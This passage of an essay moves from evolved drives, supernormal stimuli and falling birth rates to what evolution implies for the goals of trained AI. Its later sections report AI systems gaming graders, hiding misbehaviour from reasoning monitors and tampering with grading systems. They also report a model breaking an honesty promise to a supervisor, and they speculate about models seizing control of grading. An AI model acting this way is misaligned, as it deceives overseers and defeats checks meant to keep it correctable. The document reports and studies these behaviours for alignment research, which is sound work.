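| Budgerigars | 94 seconds | 109 seconds | 79 seconds | 129 seconds |
| People | 5.5 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Among the sounds, both species stayed longest with the pattern of medium complexity. This fits the idea that animals are drawn to things they can learn from, because they soon learn an unchanging pattern and can't learn a random one. The result therefore gives Tooby and Cosmides' account some indirect support. However, the budgerigars stayed even longer with silence, so they may have been avoiding the other sounds rather than enjoying the medium pattern. People's average times also differed only slightly between sounds.

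Studies of other elements of music have produced mixed results. Many people enjoy consonance, the smooth effect of notes whose frequencies form simple ratios such as 3:2. *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars* found no evidence that budgerigars like it, and cites an experiment in which it made no difference to female túngara frogs. *Chicks produce consonant, sometimes jazzy, sounds* cites evidence that some birds that do not sing prefer consonant sounds from early in life, and notes that culture and experience influence how much people enjoy them. According to *Searching for the origins of musicality across species*, chimpanzees spent more time near a speaker when it played certain kinds of music than when it was silent, while another primate, the cotton-top tamarin, preferred silence.

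## Where drives no longer serve fitness

A taste for sweet food or a wish for respect can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Selection spreads a drive when individuals who get what they seek, such as sugar or respect, tend to leave more descendants. The sugar or respect is then a proxy for fitness. If the link between the two later disappears or reverses, the drive persists for a time, because selection can remove it only through differences in reproduction over many generations.

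A drive's effect on reproduction depends on how much more of something it leads people to get, and on how much the extra amount changes the number of children they raise. Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers eat 20 grams more honey a day. While food is scarce, the extra honey lets them raise 102 children for every 100 that other people raise, and after several hundred generations 99% of the population carries the variant. Then food becomes plentiful. If the extra honey no longer affects how many children carriers raise, the variant will stay common unless chance or new mutations make it rarer. If the extra honey harms carriers, so that they raise only 99 children for every 100 that other people raise, the variant will fall from 99% to 98.9% of the population in ten generations, or about 250 years. It will take more than 11,000 years to fall to half, and throughout that time its carriers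 will like honey as much as their ancestors did.

A drive can stop serving fitness when the environment changes, when people make an artificial stimulus stronger than any natural one, or when they find a way to get the reward without the result that once followed.

### Sugar

The taste for sugar suits an environment that many people no longer live in. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes sugar and fat as the scarcest and most critical foods of 50,000 years ago. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, while bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied. People's tastes have not adjusted. *Adaptation Executors* points out that if tastes tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

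Ice cream is new in combining sugar, fat and salt and in being constantly available. The essay also claims that it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, but this is wrong for each ingredient taken separately, since honey is about 80% sugar and many nuts are more than half fat.

A drive can damage health without reducing fitness. Diabetes and heart disease mostly kill people who have finished having children, so a strong taste for sugar may now have little effect on reproduction. If so, selection is doing little to remove it.

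### Supernormal stimuli

According to The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, Tinbergen found in the 1930s that birds with small, pale blue, grey-speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots. Male sticklebacks ignored a real rival to fight a dummy with a redder underside. A rotating cylinder with brown stripes aroused male silver-washed fritillary butterflies more than a live female did. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli.

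Selection can fit a drive only to the range of things that ancestors encountered. Suppose a bird's eggs are between 3 and 4 centimetres long and the larger ones hatch more often. A bird that always prefers the larger of two eggs will do well, and its preference needs no upper limit, because none of the eggs is too large. But the same preference will make it leave its clutch for a 15-centimetre dummy.

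Tinbergen's best-known work on the subject concerned herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on their parent's beak. In 1950, Tinbergen and a colleague reported that chicks responded more to a very long, thin model of the beak than to a normal one (recounted in Hailman, *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*). In an abstract reposted by Machteld (2013), the biologist Carel ten Cate showed that Tinbergen's own later accounts of the methods and results of one gull experiment drifted far from the original data.

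A stronger signal does not always produce a stronger response. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and biologists have suspected that a cuckoo chick's begging calls are a supernormal stimulus to the birds that feed it. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes playing such calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less. To show that a film or a snack is supernormal, and not just hard to resist, researchers would therefore have to identify the feature that people respond to and show that the response keeps growing when the feature goes beyond its natural range.

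### Contraception

Contraception lets couples have the pleasure and closeness of sex without conceiving a child. For most of human history, people who wanted sex usually had children, whether or not they wanted any, and people who cared about their children raised more of them. Selection could therefore work through a desire for sex and a concern for children, without anyone wanting descendants as such.

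Some researchers explain low birth rates mainly by what *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls "adaptive lag". On this view, contraception separates sex from reproduction, and selection has not shaped people's minds to choose the best family size. But contraception explains only how people manage to have few children, not why they want few, and small families were common before the most effective methods existed. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, who had 1.7 children on average. Most started their families in the 1940s and 1950s, before the contraceptive pill went on sale.

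### How far birth rates have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age continued. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. According to United Nations figures reported in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026), 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68% of the world's people, are below this level.

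Several fertility rates are the lowest on record or close to it. Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* describes a tenth consecutive year of decline. The European Union's rate is the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026). Germany's is the lowest since 1997, according to the federal statistical office's *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*. South Korea's rate reached 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, but The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* reports increases in the next two years. By September 2026, births there had risen for 27 months in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Very low rates are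 no longer confined to rich countries, as figures in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* show.

| Place | Period | Children per woman | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2025 | 0.80 | The Straits Times |
| South Korea | July to September 2026 | 0.90 | The Korea Times |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 | Qazinform |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 | Qazinform |
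| Japan | 2025 | 1.14 | Japan Herald |
| Germany | 2025 | 1.32 | Statistisches Bundesamt |
| European Union | 2024 | 1.34 | Eurostat |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 | Qazinform |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 | Qazinform |

At South Korea's 2025 fertility rate, each generation would be about 38% the size of the one before. China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, or 5.63 per 1,000 people, which AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026) describes as the lowest since 1949.

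The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility is now at or just below replacement. They put it at no more than 2.19 children per woman in 2026, compared with a replacement rate of about 2.20, which accounts for differences between countries in mortality and the ratio of boys to girls. The United Nations estimates fertility at 2.23. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge that the gap is small enough to be measurement error.

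Fertility rates can exaggerate a decline when people only postpone having children. In the United States, births fell to a record low of 53.1 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 2025, but Anews' *US fertility rate fell to record low in 2025, extending long-term decline* (2026) reports that births rose among women in their 30s and 40s. Nearly half of American women are now childless at 30, compared with 18% in the 1970s, and some will have children later.

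### Why people have fewer children

A smaller family can leave more descendants than a larger one, so a low birth rate does not by itself show that people are failing to maximise their fitness. Four children who each have a 50% chance of growing up produce two adults on average, while three who each have an 80% chance produce 2.4. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, illustrates this with a "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that reproduces as fast as possible and would not succeed in the real world. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of such a trade-off in church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

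Some researchers think modern parents face a stronger trade-off than earlier parents did between how many children they have and how much they can invest in each. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why each child now takes more from its siblings. Children no longer produce food or income, relatives are less available to help, and skilled jobs require years of education. Fewer children die from causes beyond their parents' control, so parents can also be more confident that what they invest in a child will not be wasted. If the advantages of this investment pass from one generation to the next, a small family might eventually have more descendants than a large one.

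The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan agrees that parents are investing more in fewer children but regards this as a mismatch between evolved drives and modern conditions. In Kaplan's account, selection led people to seek wealth and status and to weigh family size against them, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. Now almost every child survives and few people are too poor to have children, while the labour market gives families far more scope to compete. Parents still have fewer children to gain status, although that status no longer brings them more grandchildren.

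Low fertility could also spread by imitation, because people tend to copy those with prestige. If those who spend longest in education get the most respected jobs and have few children, others may copy the small family along with the career, without necessarily weighing the effect on their children's prospects. Imitation does not explain why successful people limited their families in the first place, but that may have a separate explanation. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* treats the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility as separate problems.

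Local conditions can't easily explain such a widespread decline in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found long-term downward trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories. They considered housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, changing norms and smartphones, and judged that none was a sufficient explanation alone. They speculate that modern societies make large families more expensive while making it easier to stay childless.

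The mismatch and imitation explanations for small families can both be right, because a tendency to copy successful people may itself no longer serve fitness. The idea that small families are adaptive makes a riskier prediction, that their descendants should eventually outnumber those of large families.

### Small families over four generations

Goodman and colleagues tested this prediction with the records of 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala. They knew how many children each person's parents had, and they traced each person's descendants up to 2009. To estimate a person's long-term fitness, they multiplied each living descendant's expected number of future children by the descendant's relatedness to that person, then added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect to have 1.2 more children would add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3.

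Small families brought social success. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. The educational benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. It lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren but shrank with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the parents' children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

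Goodman and colleagues found no corresponding gain in reproduction. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, nor did they have more children. Among people born in Uppsala, the number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated long-term fitness. The relationship was almost a straight line, whereas it would have levelled off or turned down among the largest families if an intermediate size had been best. The family size that would have left the most descendants was far above the average of 1.7 children.

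This is strong evidence that small families did not maximise fitness in Sweden, though it comes from one group of births in a country with a generous welfare state. The healthiest or most capable people may also have chosen to have the most children. Their children might then have done well despite having many siblings, and the comparison would hide some of the harm that an extra birth would do in an ordinary family. But for the adaptive account to hold, the hidden harm would have to be large enough to reverse a steep upward trend.

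### Wealth and status today

Kaplan's explanation implies that status is no longer a good proxy for reproduction. *Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Sociobiologists assumed that people use favourable circumstances to leave more descendants, but the evidence Vining reviewed showed that the wealthy and successful were having fewer children.

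However, a later study of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 found that men with higher incomes had more children in every birth cohort. The study, Kolk's (2023) *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used tax records to add up each person's income from age 20 to 60. Women with little or no income had the most children among those born in the 1940s, but the fewest in later cohorts. Much of the pattern arises because childless people have low incomes.

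The result for women depends on what counts as income. In *Income and fertility*, Kolk notes that the main figures include parental leave and child allowances, which the state usually pays to mothers. When Kolk counted only earnings, the relationship between income and fertility became positive only among the youngest women.

Elsewhere, successful women still tend to have fewer children. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that American women with higher incomes had fewer surviving children, regardless of the age at which researchers measured income. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that Chilean women of higher social position had smaller families. More educated women also tend to have fewer children in almost all Western populations, according to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently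 of socioeconomic background*. Throughout the twentieth century, Estonian women with only primary schooling had 0.5 to 0.75 more children than women with higher education.

Status may also help men reproduce in a different way than it once did. In nonindustrial societies, high-ranking men seem to gain mainly by having more partners, or more fertile ones. In Finland, *A matter of time* found that people who had lived with more partners had more children, but largely because the 8% who had never lived with a partner had so few. Among people who had lived with at least one partner, additional partners generally went with fewer children, except for the poorest men, and more years spent living with a partner went with more children. A Finnish or Swedish man with a good income may therefore benefit mainly because he is less likely to stay single. Whether wanting status helps him is less clear,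 since some men may earn more because they have a family to support.

### What a person who wanted fitness would do

A man who wanted to maximise his fitness would find sperm donation very attractive. If he raised two children and women had ten more using his sperm, he would pass on as many copies of his genes as if he had raised all 12, and other people would raise the ten at their own expense. If most men wanted to maximise their fitness, they would compete to donate and clinics could charge them. In practice, clinics have to recruit donors, and many pay them.

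Many men have never considered donating sperm, and rules often limit how many families can use one donor. Some men also dislike the thought of having children they will never know. We would expect this of someone whose drive is to care for particular children, but someone who wanted only fitness would not mind. Conversely, adoptive parents devote years to a child who may share no more of their genes than a stranger's child would. Someone trying to maximise inclusive fitness would be more likely to pay a sister to have another baby, since two extra nieces would count for as much as one extra child.

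Few people want as many descendants as possible, but many do want children. In a 2024 government survey reported by The Straits Times, South Koreans gave an average of 1.89 as their ideal number of children, while the fertility rate was 0.75. The survey asked about ideals rather than plans, and it did not measure how much people would give up to reach them. Still, the gap suggests that many people want children but often have fewer than they would like because of other wants or practical obstacles. The ideal is also modest, since people with three or four children in the Swedish data had more long-term fitness than people with two.

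### Selection on people alive now

Natural selection continues in countries with low birth rates, because some people have more children than others and part of that variation is associated with genetic differences. Researchers look for it with polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many gene variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait such as years of education. If people with high scores have fewer children, the average score falls, as the covariance term of the Price equation implies. Suppose people have two children on average and those with scores one standard deviation above the mean have 0.04 fewer. The average score will then fall by 0.04/2 = 0.02 standard deviations in a generation.

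*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that selection is acting against genetic variants associated with more education, although the effects appear small. The paper's explanation is that people with valuable skills can afford more children but also lose more income when they take time off to look after them. If the lost income matters more, they have fewer children, and variants that contribute to those skills become rarer.

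A decline of 0.02 standard deviations per generation is small, but it would add up to a whole standard deviation in 50 generations, which is fast by evolutionary standards. The estimates are uncertain, however. The scores partly reflect upbringing, because parents who pass on the variants also raise the children who inherit them. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* found conflicting results for education and income, and little information about African and Asian populations. It also reports that selection on variants linked to height in women and to body mass index in men has reversed direction in modern populations.

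Culture can easily hide such changes. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, selection strongly favours women who start having children early, yet the average age at first birth in Europe and the United States rose markedly in the late twentieth century.

Selection may now favour a direct desire for children. Before reliable contraception, people who longed for children and people who were indifferent to them could have families of similar size, because both wanted sex. Genetic differences in the desire for children would have had little effect on reproduction, so selection on them would have been weak. Now that people can choose whether to have children, the same differences could have a considerable effect.

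Animal breeders predict the speed of such a change with a simple equation:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in a trait's average over one generation. S is the strength of selection, the difference between the average of all parents, counted once for each child they have, and the average of the whole population. h² is heritability, here the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on through their genes. Suppose, for illustration, that people average 1.6 children, that those who want children one standard deviation more than average have 0.3 more of them, and that h² is 0.2. S is then 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and R is about 0.04. At that rate, the average desire for children would take about 27 generations, or 800 years, to rise by one standard deviation, which would raise the average number of children only from 1.6 to 1.9. South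 Korea's fertility rate rose by 0.08 in two years, far too quickly for selection to have been the cause.

The forecast also assumes that conditions stay the same for centuries. Selection would favour other traits that led to more births, such as carelessness with contraceptives, a taste for early marriage or impatience with long years of study. Parents may also pass on a liking for large families by example or through their religion, which could spread it faster than genes would. If a stronger desire for children did evolve, it would still be a desire for a proxy for fitness. People would want babies to hold and bring up, and most men might still have no interest in donating sperm.

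## What human evolution implies for the goals of trained AI

Many people know what inclusive fitness is, but hardly any of them have started trying to maximise it. Some AI researchers take this as a warning. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting a neural network so that its outputs score better on some measure. If natural selection favoured fitness for so long without producing minds that want it, training an AI system to be helpful may not produce one that wants to help.

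### The argument from evolution

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the general worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They argued that a trained network may come to pursue an objective of its own, which can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made human evolution a central example, first in essays and then in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

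1. For a very long time, natural selection favoured genes only according to how well they spread.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, respect and the safety of particular children. Few want to spread their genes, even now that they know how.
3. A process can therefore select hard for one thing and produce minds that want other things.
4. Training an AI system also selects hard, for a high score, without specifying what the system should want.
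5. Training an AI system on a target therefore need not make it want that target, even if the target is exactly right.

Human evolution shows that selecting for one goal can produce minds that pursue others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen by default in AI training, with disastrous results. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which disputes the prediction, quotes Soares's reasoning that our ancestors ate and mated without any idea of fitness, and that their descendants invented condoms once they could reason about it. The prediction depends on AI training resembling evolution in whatever respects caused the gap between fitness and what humans want, and most replies deny that it does.

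### Whether selection had a target

Some critics reject the first step, arguing that natural selection does not aim at fitness because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. In English towns blackened by soot, dark peppered moths spread because birds overlooked them, and pale ones spread again when the air became cleaner. Saying that selection favoured dark wings and then pale ones is more informative than saying that it favoured fitness throughout.

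Selection favoured people who wanted sex, cared for their children and sought respect, and people still do. Weighing children against other wants is not new either, since some hunter-gatherers limited their families by infanticide. On this view, the human record is encouraging for AI, because training a system to care about people would be like selecting parents to care about their children, and parental care has persisted through farming, cities and smartphones. A developer can also keep the training target fixed, whereas the traits that selection favours keep changing.

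The critics are right about how selection works, but their reply makes it too easy to claim success. A reader of Cannell's essay objected that no search can go wrong if we decide afterwards that it was for whatever it produced. Developers do have a target beforehand, but like selection, they can respond only to what a system does. A parent might get up for a crying baby out of love or out of a wish for quiet, and selection could have favoured either motive. Training that rewards considerate answers could likewise produce a system that cares about people, or one that cares about sounding considerate.

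Old drives can also lead to new behaviour. The curiosity that once led people to test which plants were edible now leads them to launch rockets, and an ancient fear of disease led to the eradication of smallpox. An ancestor would probably have admired the end of smallpox once someone had explained it. Stable drives are therefore reassuring if they were good to begin with, but it is hard to tell whether they were by watching an AI system in familiar surroundings.

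### Humanity's numbers

Cannell accepts that selection had something like a target and argues that humans have hit it. By Cannell's estimate, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. Many individuals have no children, but Cannell treats this as the failure of single parts in a design with many safeguards. If intelligence usually turned a species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other clever, extinct species, though Cannell concedes that we could not have observed our own extinction. For AI, the equivalent of human success would be systems that do not aim exactly at human welfare but increase it enormously.

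A reader replied that selection favours genes that spread faster than their rivals, whether or not the species becomes more numerous. Suppose a gene variant appears in an asexual population. Individuals without it leave 1.1 offspring each when it is rare and 0.9 when almost everyone else has it, and carriers always leave 0.05 more. The variant spreads at every stage, although the population goes from growing by 10% a generation to shrinking by 5%. So a large population is weak evidence that people want what selection favoured. Humans became numerous largely through farming and medicine, which people developed to feed and heal themselves and those they cared about.

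*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* imagines an offer in which you die now and are replaced by something devoted entirely to spreading your genes. The writer would gladly accept if the replacement instead served the writer's own considered values, so fear of death is not the only reason to refuse. The example suggests that people do not value fitness above everything else, though someone who refuses could still badly want grandchildren.

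Cannell's measure also averages over billions of people and thousands of generations, during which selection kept removing family lines that had too few children. If developers copied a single AI system everywhere, its flaws would not average out like this.

### What selection shapes and what training shapes

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that evolution produced its gap for reasons that do not apply to AI. Selection acts on genes, which build reward circuits and learning rules. The brain then learns for decades with no further input from selection, and death erases most of what it has learned. A brain that updates itself only twice a second would do so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. By contrast, AI training adjusts the network itself at every step.

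In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope writes that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the system, give it goals that don't refer to human values, and let it do billions of times as much learning as the outer process, without supervision.

Pope explains humanity's sudden rise in the same way. Culture let each generation pass on some of what it had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they already put most of their computing power into training the network directly. Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly by helping with AI research, but he expects this to be less abrupt and easier to test along the way.

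Pope also argues that modern life does not show what happens when a trained mind encounters new conditions. A person born today did not grow up on the savannah and then move to a city. People today and their distant ancestors learned from different experiences throughout their lives, so they are more like two separately trained systems.

| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model |
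|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common gene variants are | Connections between neurons | The strengths of the network's connections, called weights |
| How often feedback comes | About once in 20 years | Perhaps twice a second or more | At every training step |
| Whether a designer can inspect and correct | There is no designer | Parents and teachers can correct behaviour but cannot read the brain | Developers can test the model, partly read its internal activity and retrain it |
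| What the learner already knows | Nothing about fitness | Little at birth, a great deal later | A great deal before rewards begin, including how AI training works |
| Whether it learns from human text | No | Yes, if the person learns to read | Yes, from billions of documents |

These differences support Pope's view of the mechanism. Selection could not easily give our ancestors a desire for fitness because they had no concept of it, and the economic models described earlier imply that a perfectly informed individual should want only descendants. A language model already has concepts of honesty and human welfare when developers start to reward it, so training could give it goals based on those concepts.

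But adjusting a network directly does not guarantee the right goal, because each adjustment depends on the score, and many different goals can produce the same score. The point about separate upbringings is also less reassuring than it seems. Children on a kibbutz learned in new surroundings, but their inherited rule for recognising siblings no longer worked there. A developer who kept an old scoring rule while the tasks changed could get a similar result.

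### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and Byrnes both prefer to compare AI training with what a brain learns in one lifetime. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits reward the learning parts of the brain much as a developer's score rewards a network, and both the brain and the network take in an enormous amount of language.

This comparison is more hopeful because most children who grow up among people come to care about some of them, even though their experiences differ widely. People born blind, for example, come to care about others without ever seeing a cute face.

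Even in this comparison, rewards can produce goals that differ from what was rewarded. An adult can love a grandmother's kitchen for itself, although the original reward was for eating sugar there. Some people pursue the reward directly, through drugs, and neglect the things it once led them to do. Children start with innate rewards that selection adjusted over millions of years of social life, yet a few grow up with no concern for anyone. Developers, by contrast, have to invent the rewards for an AI system, and they have had only a few years to correct them.

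### Goals outside the training environment

By 2026 some critics wanted to drop the comparison with evolution altogether. A genome cannot spell out an abstract goal, as Turner had argued, so selection's failure to build one in tells us little about training, which sets a network's connections directly. Researchers can also now study AI systems themselves. The critics compared relying on evolution to forecasting the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars. Defenders answered that evolution was only one illustration of the general point that a good score in training does not reveal how a system achieves it or what the system will do elsewhere. Experiments can test that point without any analogy.

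In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, as it had been rewarded for doing in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remained competent but pursued something its developers had not intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a similar case from medicine, in which a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

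Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such behaviour systematically. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. Some agents learned to find one object, while others went on to learn a second, with three million moves of training for each. Brown and Young then put 108 agents into mazes with two objects each, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

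Nothing in the training determined these choices, but they were not random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would usually choose the object with the higher score. They used the formula given earlier for fights between unequal animals, with scores in place of fighting ability. They calculated the scores from some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had deliberately given them.

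Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Agents that had learned to find a second object kept some of their preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, agents preferred that feature more strongly and learned a weaker preference for the second object's other feature. Changing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences. These patterns were regular enough for Brown and Young to predict agents' preferences from their training history, so it can be possible to predict goals that nobody intended. Language models also go through several stages of training, but they learn from far more than coloured shapes, and their goals may be harder to predict.

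*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a way to produce generalization failures in language models. The model starts as a mixture of ways of behaving. Training should strengthen those that earn high rewards and weaken the others, much as natural selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer. If two ways of behaving earn the same reward on the training tasks but differ on other tasks, the rewards do not favor the better one.

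### Training on a flawed score

In CoinRun, the researchers rewarded what they wanted but the agent learned a substitute, whereas with language models the reward itself is often a substitute. Developers want honest answers and working code, but they cannot check millions of outputs by hand, so they use a grader, usually a program or another model, to score them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises such a score while undermining or bypassing the intended objective.

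The score used to train an AI system can differ from what its developers intended, a problem with no counterpart in evolution because natural selection has no intentions. An AI system that wanted exactly what its training rewarded would resemble a person who wanted only reproductive fitness. Its developers would still be disappointed, because they wanted a high score only as a sign of something else.

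*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered questions about charts and earned rewards only for using the right format. Training increased its reward by a factor of 4.7 but its accuracy by a factor of only 1.1. Accuracy rose by 0.17 for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also depended on the answer. The result shows that a rising score can be weak evidence of improving ability. It doesn't show that the model had any notion of a grader, because it could have learned the format without one.

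Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether models pursue a grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes is also an unreliable test, since the model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

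Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model took to be true. They made two copies of it and trained each further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never how AI models respond to them. The researchers then calculated

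R(grader wants the feature) − R(grader wants the opposite)

where R is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict between grader and users is essential, because a model that read only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke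 the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds that the early version would break the promise were about twice as high when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task. For the late version, they were nearly 70 times as high. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also tended to follow the grader's coding style preferences more closely, although the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had an even clearer effect, raising the model's average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

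These results are good evidence that training on scores can make a model more responsive to what it thinks the grader wants. They do not show that the model values approval for its own sake, because a model with another goal might also please graders to avoid correction. The results come mainly from programming tasks, and safety training might have changed them.

As further evidence, Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Marks and colleagues, in which models that had read invented documents about graders' preferences began to act on those preferences. They also cite a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was attending to graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Developers can therefore detect some of this behaviour during training,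 which nobody could do while natural selection was shaping human drives.

Misbehaviour in trained AI is hard to correct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The paper also describes a 2026 test at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents. The agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

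Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pursues the grader's approval might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the grading, though their experiments do not show that any model would. Such a model might behave well as long as it expects to be graded, but the experiments do not test what it would do otherwise.

### Selection among AI systems

AI systems might undergo selection as a population, which is a separate question from whether training gives any one system the wrong goals. Companies copy some models widely, build successors from them and abandon others. Traits that lead to more copying will become more common, and in animals this process eventually produced drives for survival and rank.

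In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that selection will not give AI systems the survival drives it gave living things. Living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves or they die, so selection gave them drives that serve as proxies for survival, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out poison. An AI system does not maintain itself, because data centre staff do that. People select AI systems for usefulness, so Heylighen expects them to flatter their users rather than compete with them. He cites Boudry and Friederich (2025) to support the claim that neither the selection nor the training of AI would produce a desire for power.

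Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values from the texts they learn from. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. He thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest making paperclips out of people.

He adds that no system could pursue a single goal whatever the consequences, because it would have too many possibilities to consider, much as Tooby and Cosmides argued about a brain that wanted only fitness. But chess programs cannot examine every sequence of moves either, and they still pursue a win very effectively.

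The argument about human texts fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. The o3 model had learned from human writing, much of which condemns broken promises, but its late version still broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Selecting systems for usefulness has the same weakness as training on a score, because people can select only the systems that seem useful to them.

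Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored that weakness by simulating models as collections of beliefs. Each belief had a true value, good or bad for the world, and a separate effect on the model's score in a test of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what the testers want. Models with higher scores left more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but raises the score. If ρ is the correlation between a belief's true value and its effect on the score, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

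1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

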